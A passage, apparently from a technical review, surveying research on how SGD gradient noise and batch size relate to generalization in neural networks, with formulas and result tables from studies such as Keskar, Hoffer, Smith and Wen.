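The shared direction is added twice, so the weights move furthest in the direction that helps both examples. If we remove $b$ from the training set, the shared direction weakens but remains, while the direction that helped only $b$ disappears. Learning theorists call a training procedure stable if replacing one example barely changes the result, and stable procedures have small generalization gaps.

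Chatterjee tested the idea by scrambling different fractions of the MNIST labels, from none to all. Every network eventually fitted all its training labels, but the networks learned the correctly labelled images faster than the mislabelled ones. The hypothesis predicts this because correctly labelled images have more in common, but so does any other theory in which networks learn common patterns first.

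Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, turned the idea into a measurement. Their coherence is the squared length of the mean gradient divided by the average squared length of the per-example gradients:

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{|G|^2}{|G|^2+\mathrm{tr}(C)}.$$

The squared length of the average gradient, divided by the average squared length of the per-example gradients, is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 0 when they cancel out. This ratio carries the same information as the gradient noise scale. Multiplying it by the number of examples in the sample gives roughly how many examples, including itself, each example helps. If all the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the product is 1 because each example helps only itself.

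They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and measured coherence on 50,000 images. Each image helped about 1 image at the start, about 40 at the peak in the first few epochs, around 20 during most of the learning, and about 1 again at the end. When they replaced the images with random noise, the network still fitted its training data, but coherence was much lower. Coherence therefore distinguished real data from noise during training, but a measurement on the finished network would probably have missed the difference, because the network that generalized had by then returned to the value expected of a network that fits every example separately.

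AlexNet, an older image classifier, was a partial exception. Its peak coherence on random images was surprisingly high, though still lower than on real ones. The first few layers showed the expected contrast, but the later layers had similar coherence on both kinds of data, a difference between layers that a single figure for the whole network can hide.

Chatterjee and Zielinski also proved an upper bound on the generalization gap. The bound contains the factor $\sqrt{2(1-\text{coherence})}$, and they call it extremely loose. Coherence on ImageNet peaked at 40/50,000, or 0.0008. Even if it stayed at that level throughout training, the bound would be only 0.04% lower than with no coherence at all.

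### Information-theoretic bounds

Another line of theory is based on how much information the trained weights contain about the training set. If they contain little, the training loss can't be much lower than the test loss. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used this idea to bound the gap between the two losses in terms of the gradient variance along the training path. They add Gaussian noise to the weights in the proof, but not during training. With more noise, the weights contain less information about the training set, but the loss at the final weights also changes, and the bound has to include that change.

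Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, simplified the result and chose the best amount of noise. For a run of $T$ steps, they obtained

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{R^2T}{N}\;\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tr}(H)]\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t^2\,\mathbb{E}[V_t]\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $V_t$ is the variance of the batch gradient at step $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the learning rate. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the final weights, so its trace is a measure of sharpness. The constant $R$ limits how widely the loss varies between examples. The bound also assumes that random changes to the final weights do not, on average, lower the test loss. Halving the variance at every step lowers the bound by about 21%.

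Because this is an upper limit, the gap can be small even when variance is high. The variance of a batch gradient also falls as the batch grows, so these bounds are lower for larger batches. Neu and colleagues point out that this contradicts experience, since networks trained with larger batches often generalize worse, and that their analysis does not explain how batch size affects which solution training finds. Wang and Mao found that raising the learning rate moved the variance and sharpness parts of the bound in opposite directions.

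Measured gradient variance and injected noise both appear in a related bound. If the training algorithm itself adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$ to every weight at each step, Neu and colleagues obtain

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\varepsilon_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}[V_t]}.$$

The bound on the generalization gap increases with gradient variance, which is in its numerator, and decreases with the added noise, which is in its denominator. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD* that enough added noise drives a bound of this kind to zero while making the training loss arbitrarily bad. The added noise is also artificial and equally strong in every direction, unlike the noise SGD gets from its batches.

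Wang and Mao also tracked the variance during training, in a small network on MNIST and in AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The pattern was clearest when some labels were random. The variance first fell while training and test accuracy rose together. It then rose as the network began to memorize wrong labels, and fell again as the network finished. The gap between training and test accuracy was largest at the end, when the variance was low.

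For linear regression on inputs of length 1, the average loss during training replaces the variance in their bound. The gradient of $\tfrac12(y-w\cdot x)^2$ is $-(y-w\cdot x)\,x$, and its squared length is exactly twice the loss, so in this simple case the size of the gradients provides no information beyond the loss.

### The level of training loss

The same thing happens in classification, where the effect is even stronger. Take a classifier that gives the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$ that an input $x$ has label $y=1$ rather than $y=0$. Its logistic loss is $-\ln p$ if $y=1$ and $-\ln(1-p)$ if $y=0$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $w\cdot x$ is $p-y$, so

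$$\text{gradient} = (p-y)\,x,\qquad |\text{gradient}|^2=(p-y)^2|x|^2.$$

If the prediction error $|p-y|$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 on every example, the loss falls about tenfold, from 0.105 to 0.010, while the squared gradients and the gradient variance both fall a hundredfold. Multiplying $w$ by about 2.1 is enough to produce this change. It makes the classifier more confident but leaves every predicted label the same, on both training and test data, so test accuracy doesn't change. In a deep network the gradient of every layer contains the same factor $p-y$, so the effect isn't limited to the last layer.

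When runs stop after a fixed number of epochs, as in Nakai and colleagues' benchmark, the less fitted networks can therefore combine high variance with a small gap. Stopping all networks at the same loss removes most of this effect but doesn't make their variances equal. Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.01 on every example, while another has a loss of 1 on one example in a hundred and almost none on the rest. Their average losses are equal, but if the inputs have equal lengths, the second classifier's average squared gradient is about 40 times larger because its errors are concentrated in a few examples. At equal loss, variance partly measures how unevenly the network fits its training set. This unevenness might well be related to generalization, for instance if the badly fitted examples are mislabelled.

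### The length of the weights

Many networks contain normalization layers, which subtract the mean from a set of signals and divide them by their standard deviation. If we double the weights $w$ just before such a layer, the signals, their mean and their standard deviation all double, and the output stays the same. The loss therefore satisfies $L(cw)=L(w)$ for every positive number $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

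$$c\,\nabla L(cw)=\nabla L(w),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla L(cw)=\frac{1}{c}\nabla L(w).$$

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) derives this scaling for several kinds of normalization. Halving $w$ doubles the gradient and quadruples its variance without changing the function the network computes. The gradient grows because only the direction of $w$ matters, and a change of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one.

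Weight decay shortens the weights, so it can raise the variance even if it improves generalization. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, explains how the length settles. Changing the length of $w$ doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to $w$, and each SGD step makes $w$ slightly longer. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ makes it shorter. The two effects balance when

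$$\frac{|g|}{|w|}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\varepsilon}},$$

where $g$ is the batch gradient. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at a constant learning rate, the ratio in every normalized layer converged to this value. Because the gradient is also inversely proportional to $|w|$, its squared length at the balance point grows as $\sqrt{\lambda/\varepsilon}$. Quadrupling the weight decay would thus double the squared gradient if nothing else changed, and most of the increase would be variance wherever noise dominates the batch gradient.

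There is some evidence of this in language models, although it concerns gradient length, not variance or generalization. Defazio trained a model with 120 million weights, very small by current standards, on 200 billion tokens of web text, and its gradient length more than doubled towards the end of training. Reducing the weight decay in step with the learning rate removed most of the increase and also lowered the loss. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) compares two weight decay values in a training method that needs no learning-rate schedule. The gradient length more than doubled during training with a weight decay of 0.05 and was steadier with 0.002. According to Defazio, noise and the scale set by normalization layers largely determine gradient length in one-pass training, so these increases probably reflect higher variance.

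### Corrections

Several corrections could remove one or both distortions. The table shows how each measure changes in two simple cases that leave the predicted labels unchanged. In the first, a logistic classifier's prediction error falls from 0.1 to 0.01 on every example. In the second, the weights before a normalization layer shrink by half.

| Measure | Errors fall from 0.1 to 0.01 | Weights shrink by half |
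|---|---|---|
| Gradient variance | Falls 100-fold | Rises 4-fold |
| Variance times squared weight length | Falls 100-fold if the weight length is held fixed | No change |
| Gradient noise scale of one layer | No change | No change |
| Average squared gradient divided by curvature | Falls 11-fold | No change |

The second measure uses the gradient multiplied by the length of the weights, which *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) calls the effective gradient. It equals the gradient the layer would have if its weights had length 1. Removing the effect of loss as well would require comparing networks at equal training loss.

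The gradient noise scale looks best in the table, but it is hard to use on a finished network. The mean gradient approaches zero as training converges, so the ratio depends heavily on when training stopped. This instability may be why a similar ratio hardly correlated with the generalization gap in two of Nakai and colleagues' three architectures. Another possible reason is that much of the correlation between plain variance and the gap came from the overall size of the gradients, which the ratio removes.

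Dividing by curvature has a longer history. An error in the training gradient shifts the minimum of the loss, and the shift is smaller where the loss curves more steeply. The resulting estimate of the gap is Takeuchi's information criterion, a statistical formula from 1976:

$$\text{gap}\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C),$$

where $C$ is now the average of $g_i g_i^{\top}$, which is nearly the covariance when the mean gradient is short. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, tested it on small networks, with images reduced to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly. The criterion followed the gap closely across five architectures and three data sets, and curvature alone did much worse. However, they computed both matrices on test images, where large gradients already indicate wrong answers. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class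 Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) makes a related objection to a cheaper version that divides one trace by another: it relies on the sheer size of the matrices, which grows with the rate of misclassification.

In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) extended the test to more than 5,000 networks with up to 134 million weights. They had to approximate the criterion because an exact calculation for even an eight-layer ResNet would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory. The approximation correlated well with the generalization gap in networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network changes so little during training that its outputs are almost linear in its weights. The correlation disappeared outside that regime, where networks learn new features as they train.

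Either distortion could explain why Nakai and colleagues found negative correlations when they varied weight decay. Stronger weight decay keeps the training loss higher and the weight norm smaller, both of which raise the variance, and it often reduces the generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues found a positive correlation for weight decay when they stopped training at a fixed loss and folded the normalization layers into the weights, which removes the arbitrary weight norm. Because they made both corrections at once, we can't tell from their result which one mattered, or whether either did.

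Applying the corrections one at a time to the same networks would separate the two explanations, but neither group reports doing so. The level of fit is the likelier cause if the negative sign disappears at equal training loss without any adjustment for weight length, while weight length is likelier if the sign disappears only after that adjustment. Testing networks without normalization layers would also help, because weight decay should still produce the negative sign in them if the level of fit is the cause.

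## Experiments that change the noise during training

Experimenters can change the noise themselves and compare the trained networks, which can avoid the confounding by hyperparameters that weakens correlation studies. They usually change the batch size. Over a fixed number of epochs, though, a larger batch also means fewer steps, and it often needs a different learning rate. Much of the work since 2016 has tried to separate these effects, mostly in networks trained for many epochs on small images. The experiments manipulate injected noise but do not control the measured gradient variance.

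### Large batches and sharp minima

Practitioners had long noticed that training with large batches can produce worse networks. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 and again with batches containing 10% of the training data (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They used Adam, trained until the loss stopped improving, and repeated each run five times. They also measured sharpness by searching for the largest rise in training loss when each weight could move by up to 0.001 × (1 + its absolute value). When the loss is near zero, a sharpness of 100 means the loss can rise by about 1 within that range.

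| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch 256 (%) | Test accuracy, 10% batch (%) | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, 10% batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 30 | 259 |
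| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had fit their training data. Their test accuracy never peaked and then declined, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Keskar and colleagues concluded that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of narrow valleys of the loss and into wide ones, where the same noise is too weak to push them out again. With large batches, the weights stay in the first valley they reach.

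To examine this, they trained a network with batches of 256, saved its weights after every epoch, and continued from each saved point with large batches. When the noisy small-batch phase lasted only a few epochs, the large-batch training that followed reached sharp solutions and accuracy did not improve.

The experiment shows that batch size affects both sharpness and test accuracy, but not that the change in sharpness causes the change in accuracy. The measure of sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights, an objection Dinh and colleagues raised soon afterwards. A CIFAR-10 network takes about 195 steps per epoch with batches of 256 but only ten with batches of 5,000, and training both networks until the loss stops improving doesn't ensure that they take the same number of steps.

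### Too few steps

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that the main cause was too few steps. They observed that the weights' distance from their starting point grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching a wide valley at distance $d$ therefore takes on the order of $e^d$ steps, and a large-batch run of the usual number of epochs ends long before that.

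They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for the Wide-ResNet) and then added three changes, one after another. First, they raised the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes. Next, they computed batch-normalization statistics on groups of 128 images within the large batch, which they called ghost batch normalization. Finally, they extended training until the large-batch run had taken as many steps as the small-batch run. The table gives validation accuracy in percent.

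| Network and data | Small batch | Batch 4,096 | Plus higher learning rate | Plus ghost normalization | Plus equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27 | 97.05 | 97.55 | 97.60 | 98.53 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.40 | 88.20 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.10 | 88.60 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
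| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.50 | 63.20 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

With all three changes, the large batch did as well as the small one or slightly better, except in the Wide-ResNet, where it was 0.13 points worse. For ResNet-44, the large batch had been 6.7 points worse before the changes. Changing the learning rate added 3.2 points, ghost normalization 1.2, and the additional steps 2.6. The extra steps take much more computation, because running the same number of steps with a batch 32 times larger means 32 times as many epochs.

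Hoffer and colleagues concluded that large batches have no inherent generalization problem. But their changes also restored the noise, so the result doesn't show that noise is irrelevant. The random part of one step has covariance $\varepsilon^2C/B$, where $C$ is the gradient covariance, and raising $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$ keeps this constant. Since both runs also took the same number of steps, the large-batch run received about as much total noise as the small-batch run, as long as $C$ was similar in both.

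The researchers also tried restoring the noise without changing the learning rate. They multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with mean 1, which leaves the average step unchanged, and chose the spread of these numbers so that the noise matched that of a small batch. The results were similar to those with the higher learning rate, so the higher rate probably helped mainly by adding noise rather than by lengthening the average step.

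Other groups raise the learning rate in direct proportion to the batch size. This rule suits comparisons at equal epochs because it keeps the total noise covariance per epoch the same. An epoch has $N/B$ steps, so its total noise covariance is $(N/B)(\varepsilon^2C/B) = N(\varepsilon/B)^2C$, and the rule keeps $\varepsilon/B$ fixed. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that this rule, with a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start, allowed batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet without loss of accuracy. One would expect this result if noise matters, since the rule preserves the noise.

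### Tuned learning rates and equal steps

In 2018, Shallue and colleagues argued that much of the small-batch advantage came from badly tuned learning rates at large batch sizes, or from comparisons at equal epochs, where small batches take more steps. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, designed their experiments to avoid both problems. They searched for the best learning rate at every batch size, trained each network up to 15 times per learning rate, and averaged the best 12 runs.

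At equal epochs, a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 by SGD without momentum showed two regimes. Up to a batch size of about 512, the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size and test accuracy stayed constant. Beyond 512, the best learning rate stopped rising and accuracy fell. The curvature of the loss limits the learning rate $\varepsilon$. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a noiseless step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\varepsilon\lambda$, so the weights diverge once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2/\lambda$. Up to the limit, raising the learning rate with the batch size can keep the injected noise constant. Beyond it, a larger batch must reduce the noise, so a benefit of noise should become visible there.

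Smith and colleagues therefore trained the same network, now with momentum, for 9,765 steps at every batch size. The epoch counts in this table follow from the number of steps, the batch size and the 50,000 training images. The last column gives the best learning rate divided by the batch size, scaled so that the value for a batch size of 2,048 is 1.

| Batch size | Epochs | Final training loss | Test accuracy (%) | Learning rate / batch size |
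|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 94.5 | 2 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.025 | 94.7 | 1 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6 | 1/8 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5 | 1/2 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9 | 1/4 |

The network trained with batches of 16,384 saw eight times as much data as the one trained with 2,048 and reached a lower training loss, but its test accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Shorter runs at 16,384 did no better, so the gap was not simply due to overfitting from the extra epochs. The experiments also rule out too few steps, a badly chosen learning rate and too little computation as explanations, at least for the learning-rate schedule used. Moderate batches did best, however, and the smallest batch size in the table did worse than all but the two largest.

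The last column fits less well. The batch of 8,192 lost only 0.3 points, though it should have done worst if the ratio of learning rate to batch size determined accuracy. The formula for injected noise assumes small learning rates, and Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) show mathematically in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* why the proportional rule fails when the learning rate is large or the batch is small. Results for the two largest batches also varied much more between runs, so part of the drop may come from training close to the limit of stability.

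The effect also appeared in other networks, but its strength varied widely. In this table, "larger batch" means the largest batch that still reached a lower training loss than the best batch after the same number of steps.

| Network and data | Best batch | Score | Larger batch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet without batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 94.6% | 2,048 | 93.0% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2,048 | 80.2% | 8,192 | 78.1% |
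| Wide-ResNet without batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.4% | 1,024 | 76.0% |
| LSTM, Penn Treebank (perplexity, lower is better) | 64 | 81.7 | 256 | 92.2 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST (squared error, lower is better) | 64 | 2.91 | 1,024 | 2.96 |

The LSTM, a recurrent language model of a type that transformers have replaced, had two layers of 650 units and trained for many epochs on a small collection of text. The LSTM showed a large effect, while the autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, showed almost none. On ImageNet, Smith and colleagues compared only runs of equal epochs. ResNet-50 with momentum reached 77.0% accuracy with batches of 256 and 76.8% with batches of 4,096, in one run each. The learning rate was still rising in proportion to the batch size, so those batches were probably too small to show a drop in accuracy. Smith and colleagues note that Shallue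 and colleagues saw very large batches do worse on this task and argued that explicit regularization could narrow the difference.

### The best amount of noise

If too little noise hurts and too much prevents learning, some intermediate amount should be best. Smith and Le found such an optimum in a network with one hidden layer of 800 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They fixed the learning rate at 1.0 and varied the batch size from one image to all 1,000. After 10,000 steps, the networks with batches below about ten had learned nothing, and test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size and declined towards the full batch. When they changed the learning rate, the best batch size changed in proportion over two orders of magnitude, as expected if their ratio is what matters. Above a learning rate of about 3, accuracy fell at every batch size. The difference between small and full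 batches shrank considerably when they added a penalty on large weights, so noise and explicit regularization partly substitute for each other.

Smith and colleagues asked whether longer training makes noise unnecessary. They trained the CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet for between 50 and 6,400 epochs, with the batch size fixed at 64. Over this range, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that gave the highest test accuracy fell by only a factor of 2. They then tuned the initial and final learning rates separately. Beyond 400 epochs, the best initial rate was constant, while the best final rate kept falling. The initial rate that gave the highest test accuracy was always higher than the one that minimized training loss, and the final rate was always lower. Noise therefore seems to help early in training and to hurt if it stays high until the end. The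 autoencoder was again an exception. Its best learning rate for test error did fall with longer training, apparently because a higher rate made it overfit before the first scheduled cut.

The best amount of noise also depends on the size of the network. Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, trained families of networks that differed only in width, with 20 runs at each setting and a constant learning rate. They searched for the best noise level once by varying the batch size and once by varying the learning rate, and the two searches agreed. Because a disturbance of a given size matters more to small weights, they divided the injected noise by the squared size of the initial weights:

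$$\text{normalized noise} = \frac{1}{s^2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon N}{B(1-m)},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights and $m$ the momentum. Without batch normalization, the best normalized noise was proportional to width in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

The effect of width on the best ratio of learning rate to batch size depends on how the network is initialized. Under standard initialization, $s^2$ is inversely proportional to width, so doubling the width already doubles the normalized noise, and the best ratio stays the same. In an alternative scheme that keeps $s$ constant and rescales the signals instead, doubling the width doubles the best ratio. With batch normalization, the trend persisted in residual networks but was much weaker in plain convolutional ones.

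Wider networks were more accurate, but mostly because their accuracy peaked at a higher noise level. At equal normalized noise below the optimum, wide and narrow networks did about equally well. Park and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this.

They point out that very wide networks would need very small batches. Under standard initialization, the largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to width, so the batch size has to shrink in the same proportion to keep the best ratio between them. If a network can use batches of at most 512 without losing accuracy, one eight times as wide could use at most 64. At some width the required batch would be smaller than one example, and extra width would stop helping unless another form of regularization replaced the noise. This prediction extrapolates from fully connected layers of at most 1,024 units and residual networks at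 most eight times their base width, all trained for many epochs. It can't be applied directly to language models, where the choice of batch size involves other considerations.

### Noise of equal size and different shape

So far the experiments changed how much noise training injects. Noise of a given total variance can also have different shapes. Isotropic noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas the noise of SGD is concentrated in a few. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated why this could matter. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately $\tfrac12\theta^\top H\theta$, where $\theta$ is the displacement of the weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Noise with covariance $\Sigma$ per unit of time gives the weights a covariance of about $t\Sigma$ after a short time $t$, so the expected rise in loss is

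$$\frac{t}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma).$$

The weights can leave the valley sooner when the loss rises faster. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights and its loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in the others. If the noise is isotropic with a total variance of 1, the curved direction gets 1/10,000 of that variance, and $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$ is 0.01. If the same total variance lies entirely in the curved direction, the trace is 100. SGD noise tends to be concentrated in curved directions, because near a good minimum the gradients of different examples differ most where the loss curves most.

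To test the prediction, Zhu and colleagues trained a network with 11,330 weights on 1,200 Fashion-MNIST images, 200 of which had random labels. After 3,000 steps of noiseless gradient descent, the network fitted all the training labels. They then continued training from that point with different kinds of noise. SGD with batches of 20 escaped to flatter solutions with better test accuracy. Training also escaped to such solutions with artificial noise built from the leading directions of either the gradient covariance or the curvature, scaled to the same total variance. It did not escape with isotropic noise, either at equal variance or at the strength they had tuned for the best result. Larger networks on CIFAR-10 and house-number images gave consistent results, although the computation required limited the kinds of noise they could compare.

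In *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise*, Wen, Luk and colleagues (2019) trained with batches of 4,096 and, from the start of training, added enough noise to match the level of a batch of 128. In one version, the added noise had approximately the full covariance of SGD noise. A diagonal version matched the variance of SGD noise for each weight but made the noise independent across weights. An isotropic version spread the same total variance evenly over the weights. They tuned the learning-rate schedule for each method and trained all methods for the same number of epochs. The table shows validation accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

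| Network and data | Batch 4,096 | Plus isotropic noise | Plus diagonal noise | Batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 88.89 | 90.29 | 90.79 | 91.15 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91.81 | 92.91 | 93.19 | 93.25 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 69.45 | 71.35 | 72.11 | 72.83 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 91.93 | 92.33 | 92.88 | 93.42 |
| Wider ResNet-44, CIFAR-100 | 73.13 | 73.77 | 74.26 | 75.55 |

The three large-batch columns have the same batch size and number of steps, so the improvement from left to right comes from the added noise, apart from any difference in the tuned learning rates. A correlation study could not support that conclusion. In every row, diagonal noise did better than isotropic noise of the same variance, so the shape of the noise matters as well as its variance. The comparison with batches of 128 is harder to interpret because the small-batch networks took 32 times as many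 steps in the same number of epochs.

The shape of the noise also affected the speed of training. Small batches, large batches with full-covariance noise and large batches with diagonal noise had gradient estimates with roughly the same variance. But training error fell much faster with diagonal noise than with the other two, about as fast as with large batches and no added noise. For a quadratic loss, Wen and colleagues proved a bound on the remaining error that contains $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$, the same quantity that sets the speed of escape in Zhu and colleagues' calculation. Noise along the steep directions both drives the weights out of sharp minima and slows their approach to any minimum.

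The two studies had different results with diagonal noise. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the network stayed trapped in a sharp minimum, as it did with isotropic noise. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, diagonal noise recovered between 47% and 96% of the accuracy lost to large batches in the networks in the table. The different starting points may explain this. Noise too weak to push a network out of a sharp minimum might still steer it away from one early in training, before the weights settle. Wen and colleagues' large batches also kept some SGD noise in addition to the diagonal noise.

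The correlation between noise at successive steps can matter as much as the noise's direction. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, added noise to gradient descent so that each disturbance tends to cancel the one before. Suppose every step adds a new random vector and subtracts the previous one. If each vector has variance $\sigma^2$ per weight, each disturbance has variance $2\sigma^2$. The sum over $n$ steps is only the last vector minus the first, so its variance is also $2\sigma^2$, whereas independent disturbances of the same size would accumulate a variance of $2n\sigma^2$. On a variety of problems, anticorrelated noise gave significantly better generalization than independent noise or none. In Orvieto and colleagues' theoretical analysis, it moves the weights towards wider minima, while the other two methods get stuck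 or even diverge.

More noise can still improve generalization when its shape comes from the data. *Improved generalization by noise enhancement* (Mori and Ueda, 2020) amplified SGD noise without changing the learning rate or batch size, and found that large batches with amplified noise generalized better than small batches. This result is hard to attribute to the number of steps or the average step length. But amplifying the noise also changes the path of the weights, and with it the sharpness of the loss, the weight norm and the measured gradient variance, so even a clean intervention on noise does not reveal which of these produced the improvement.

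### When noise helps and when it harms

In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) varied the noise level, the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights. They found that noise was useful or harmful depending on the training regime. A network with a large initial scale trains in the nearly linear neural tangent kernel regime, also called "lazy". Increasing the noise and reducing the initial scale both take the network out of this regime, but the two changes can have opposite effects on test performance.

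They also found that noise affects the trained network only above a certain level, which follows a power law in the number of training examples. From this they infer that noise acts mainly late in training, when the network is fitting its last examples, because a network under noise must develop a stronger signal before it fits every example. Smith and colleagues' tuned learning rates suggested instead that noise matters most early in training. Both groups could be right in their own settings, since Smith and colleagues studied the best schedule and the other group studied the point at which training stops.

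In some models, noise has no lasting effect. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. Such a network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. SGD noise mainly changes how long the network takes to move from one pattern to the next and leaves the order the same. If the labels contain no errors, the noise disappears and the weights end at the solution that gradient descent without noise would have found. Smith and Le likewise saw no difference between small and large batches in linear classifiers, whose loss has no sharp minima. The benefit of noise in image classifiers therefore probably depends on the nonlinear units, which allow many solutions that fit the training data equally well but differ on new data.

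## Why noisier training can end with lower gradient variance

Networks trained with more injected noise often end up with lower measured gradient variance, and two mechanisms could explain this. First, taking steps of finite length has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty on gradient variance, and this penalty grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. Second, noisy training is unstable where curvature and gradient variance are both high, so it can't settle there. Several groups have tested the first mechanism by adding the penalty explicitly to training with little or no injected noise, and this usually recovered most of the accuracy lost by reducing the noise. But the penalty also changes sharpness and slows memorization, so the experiments don't prove that low variance itself improves generalization.

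### A penalty hidden in the steps

With infinitely small steps, the weights would move smoothly down the loss. Finite steps follow a slightly different path. For a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12w^2$, the gradient is $w$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\varepsilon=0.1$ multiplies the weight by 0.9. Smooth descent for the same time multiplies it by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.9048$, because the gradient shrinks along the way. Adding $\varepsilon/4$ times the squared gradient changes the loss to $0.525w^2$. Smooth descent on this new loss multiplies the weight by $e^{-0.105}\approx0.9003$, almost exactly matching the discrete step. Gradient descent therefore behaves as if it were smoothly minimizing the loss plus a small penalty on the squared gradient. Numerical analysts call this kind of calculation backward error analysis.

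Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended it to SGD. The idea is visible with one weight and an epoch of two batches. Let the batches have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the starting weight, and curvatures $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first step moves the weight by $-\varepsilon g_1$, which changes the gradient of the second batch by $-\varepsilon h_2g_1$. If the batches come in the opposite order, the first batch's gradient changes by $-\varepsilon h_1g_2$ instead. Averaged over the two orders, the epoch moves the weight by

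$$-\varepsilon(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}(h_2g_1+h_1g_2).$$

Smooth descent on the average loss of the two batches, for the same total time $2\varepsilon$, would move it by

$$-\varepsilon(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}(h_1+h_2)(g_1+g_2).$$

The second expression has two extra terms, $\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}(h_1g_1+h_2g_2)$. SGD lacks them because it computes each batch's gradient before the step and keeps it fixed during the step. Since $h_1$ is the derivative of $g_1$, and $h_2$ of $g_2$, the missing terms are the derivative of $\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{4}(g_1^2+g_2^2)$. Dividing by the time $2\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon/4$ times the average squared batch gradient, which is the penalty that would make smooth descent match SGD.

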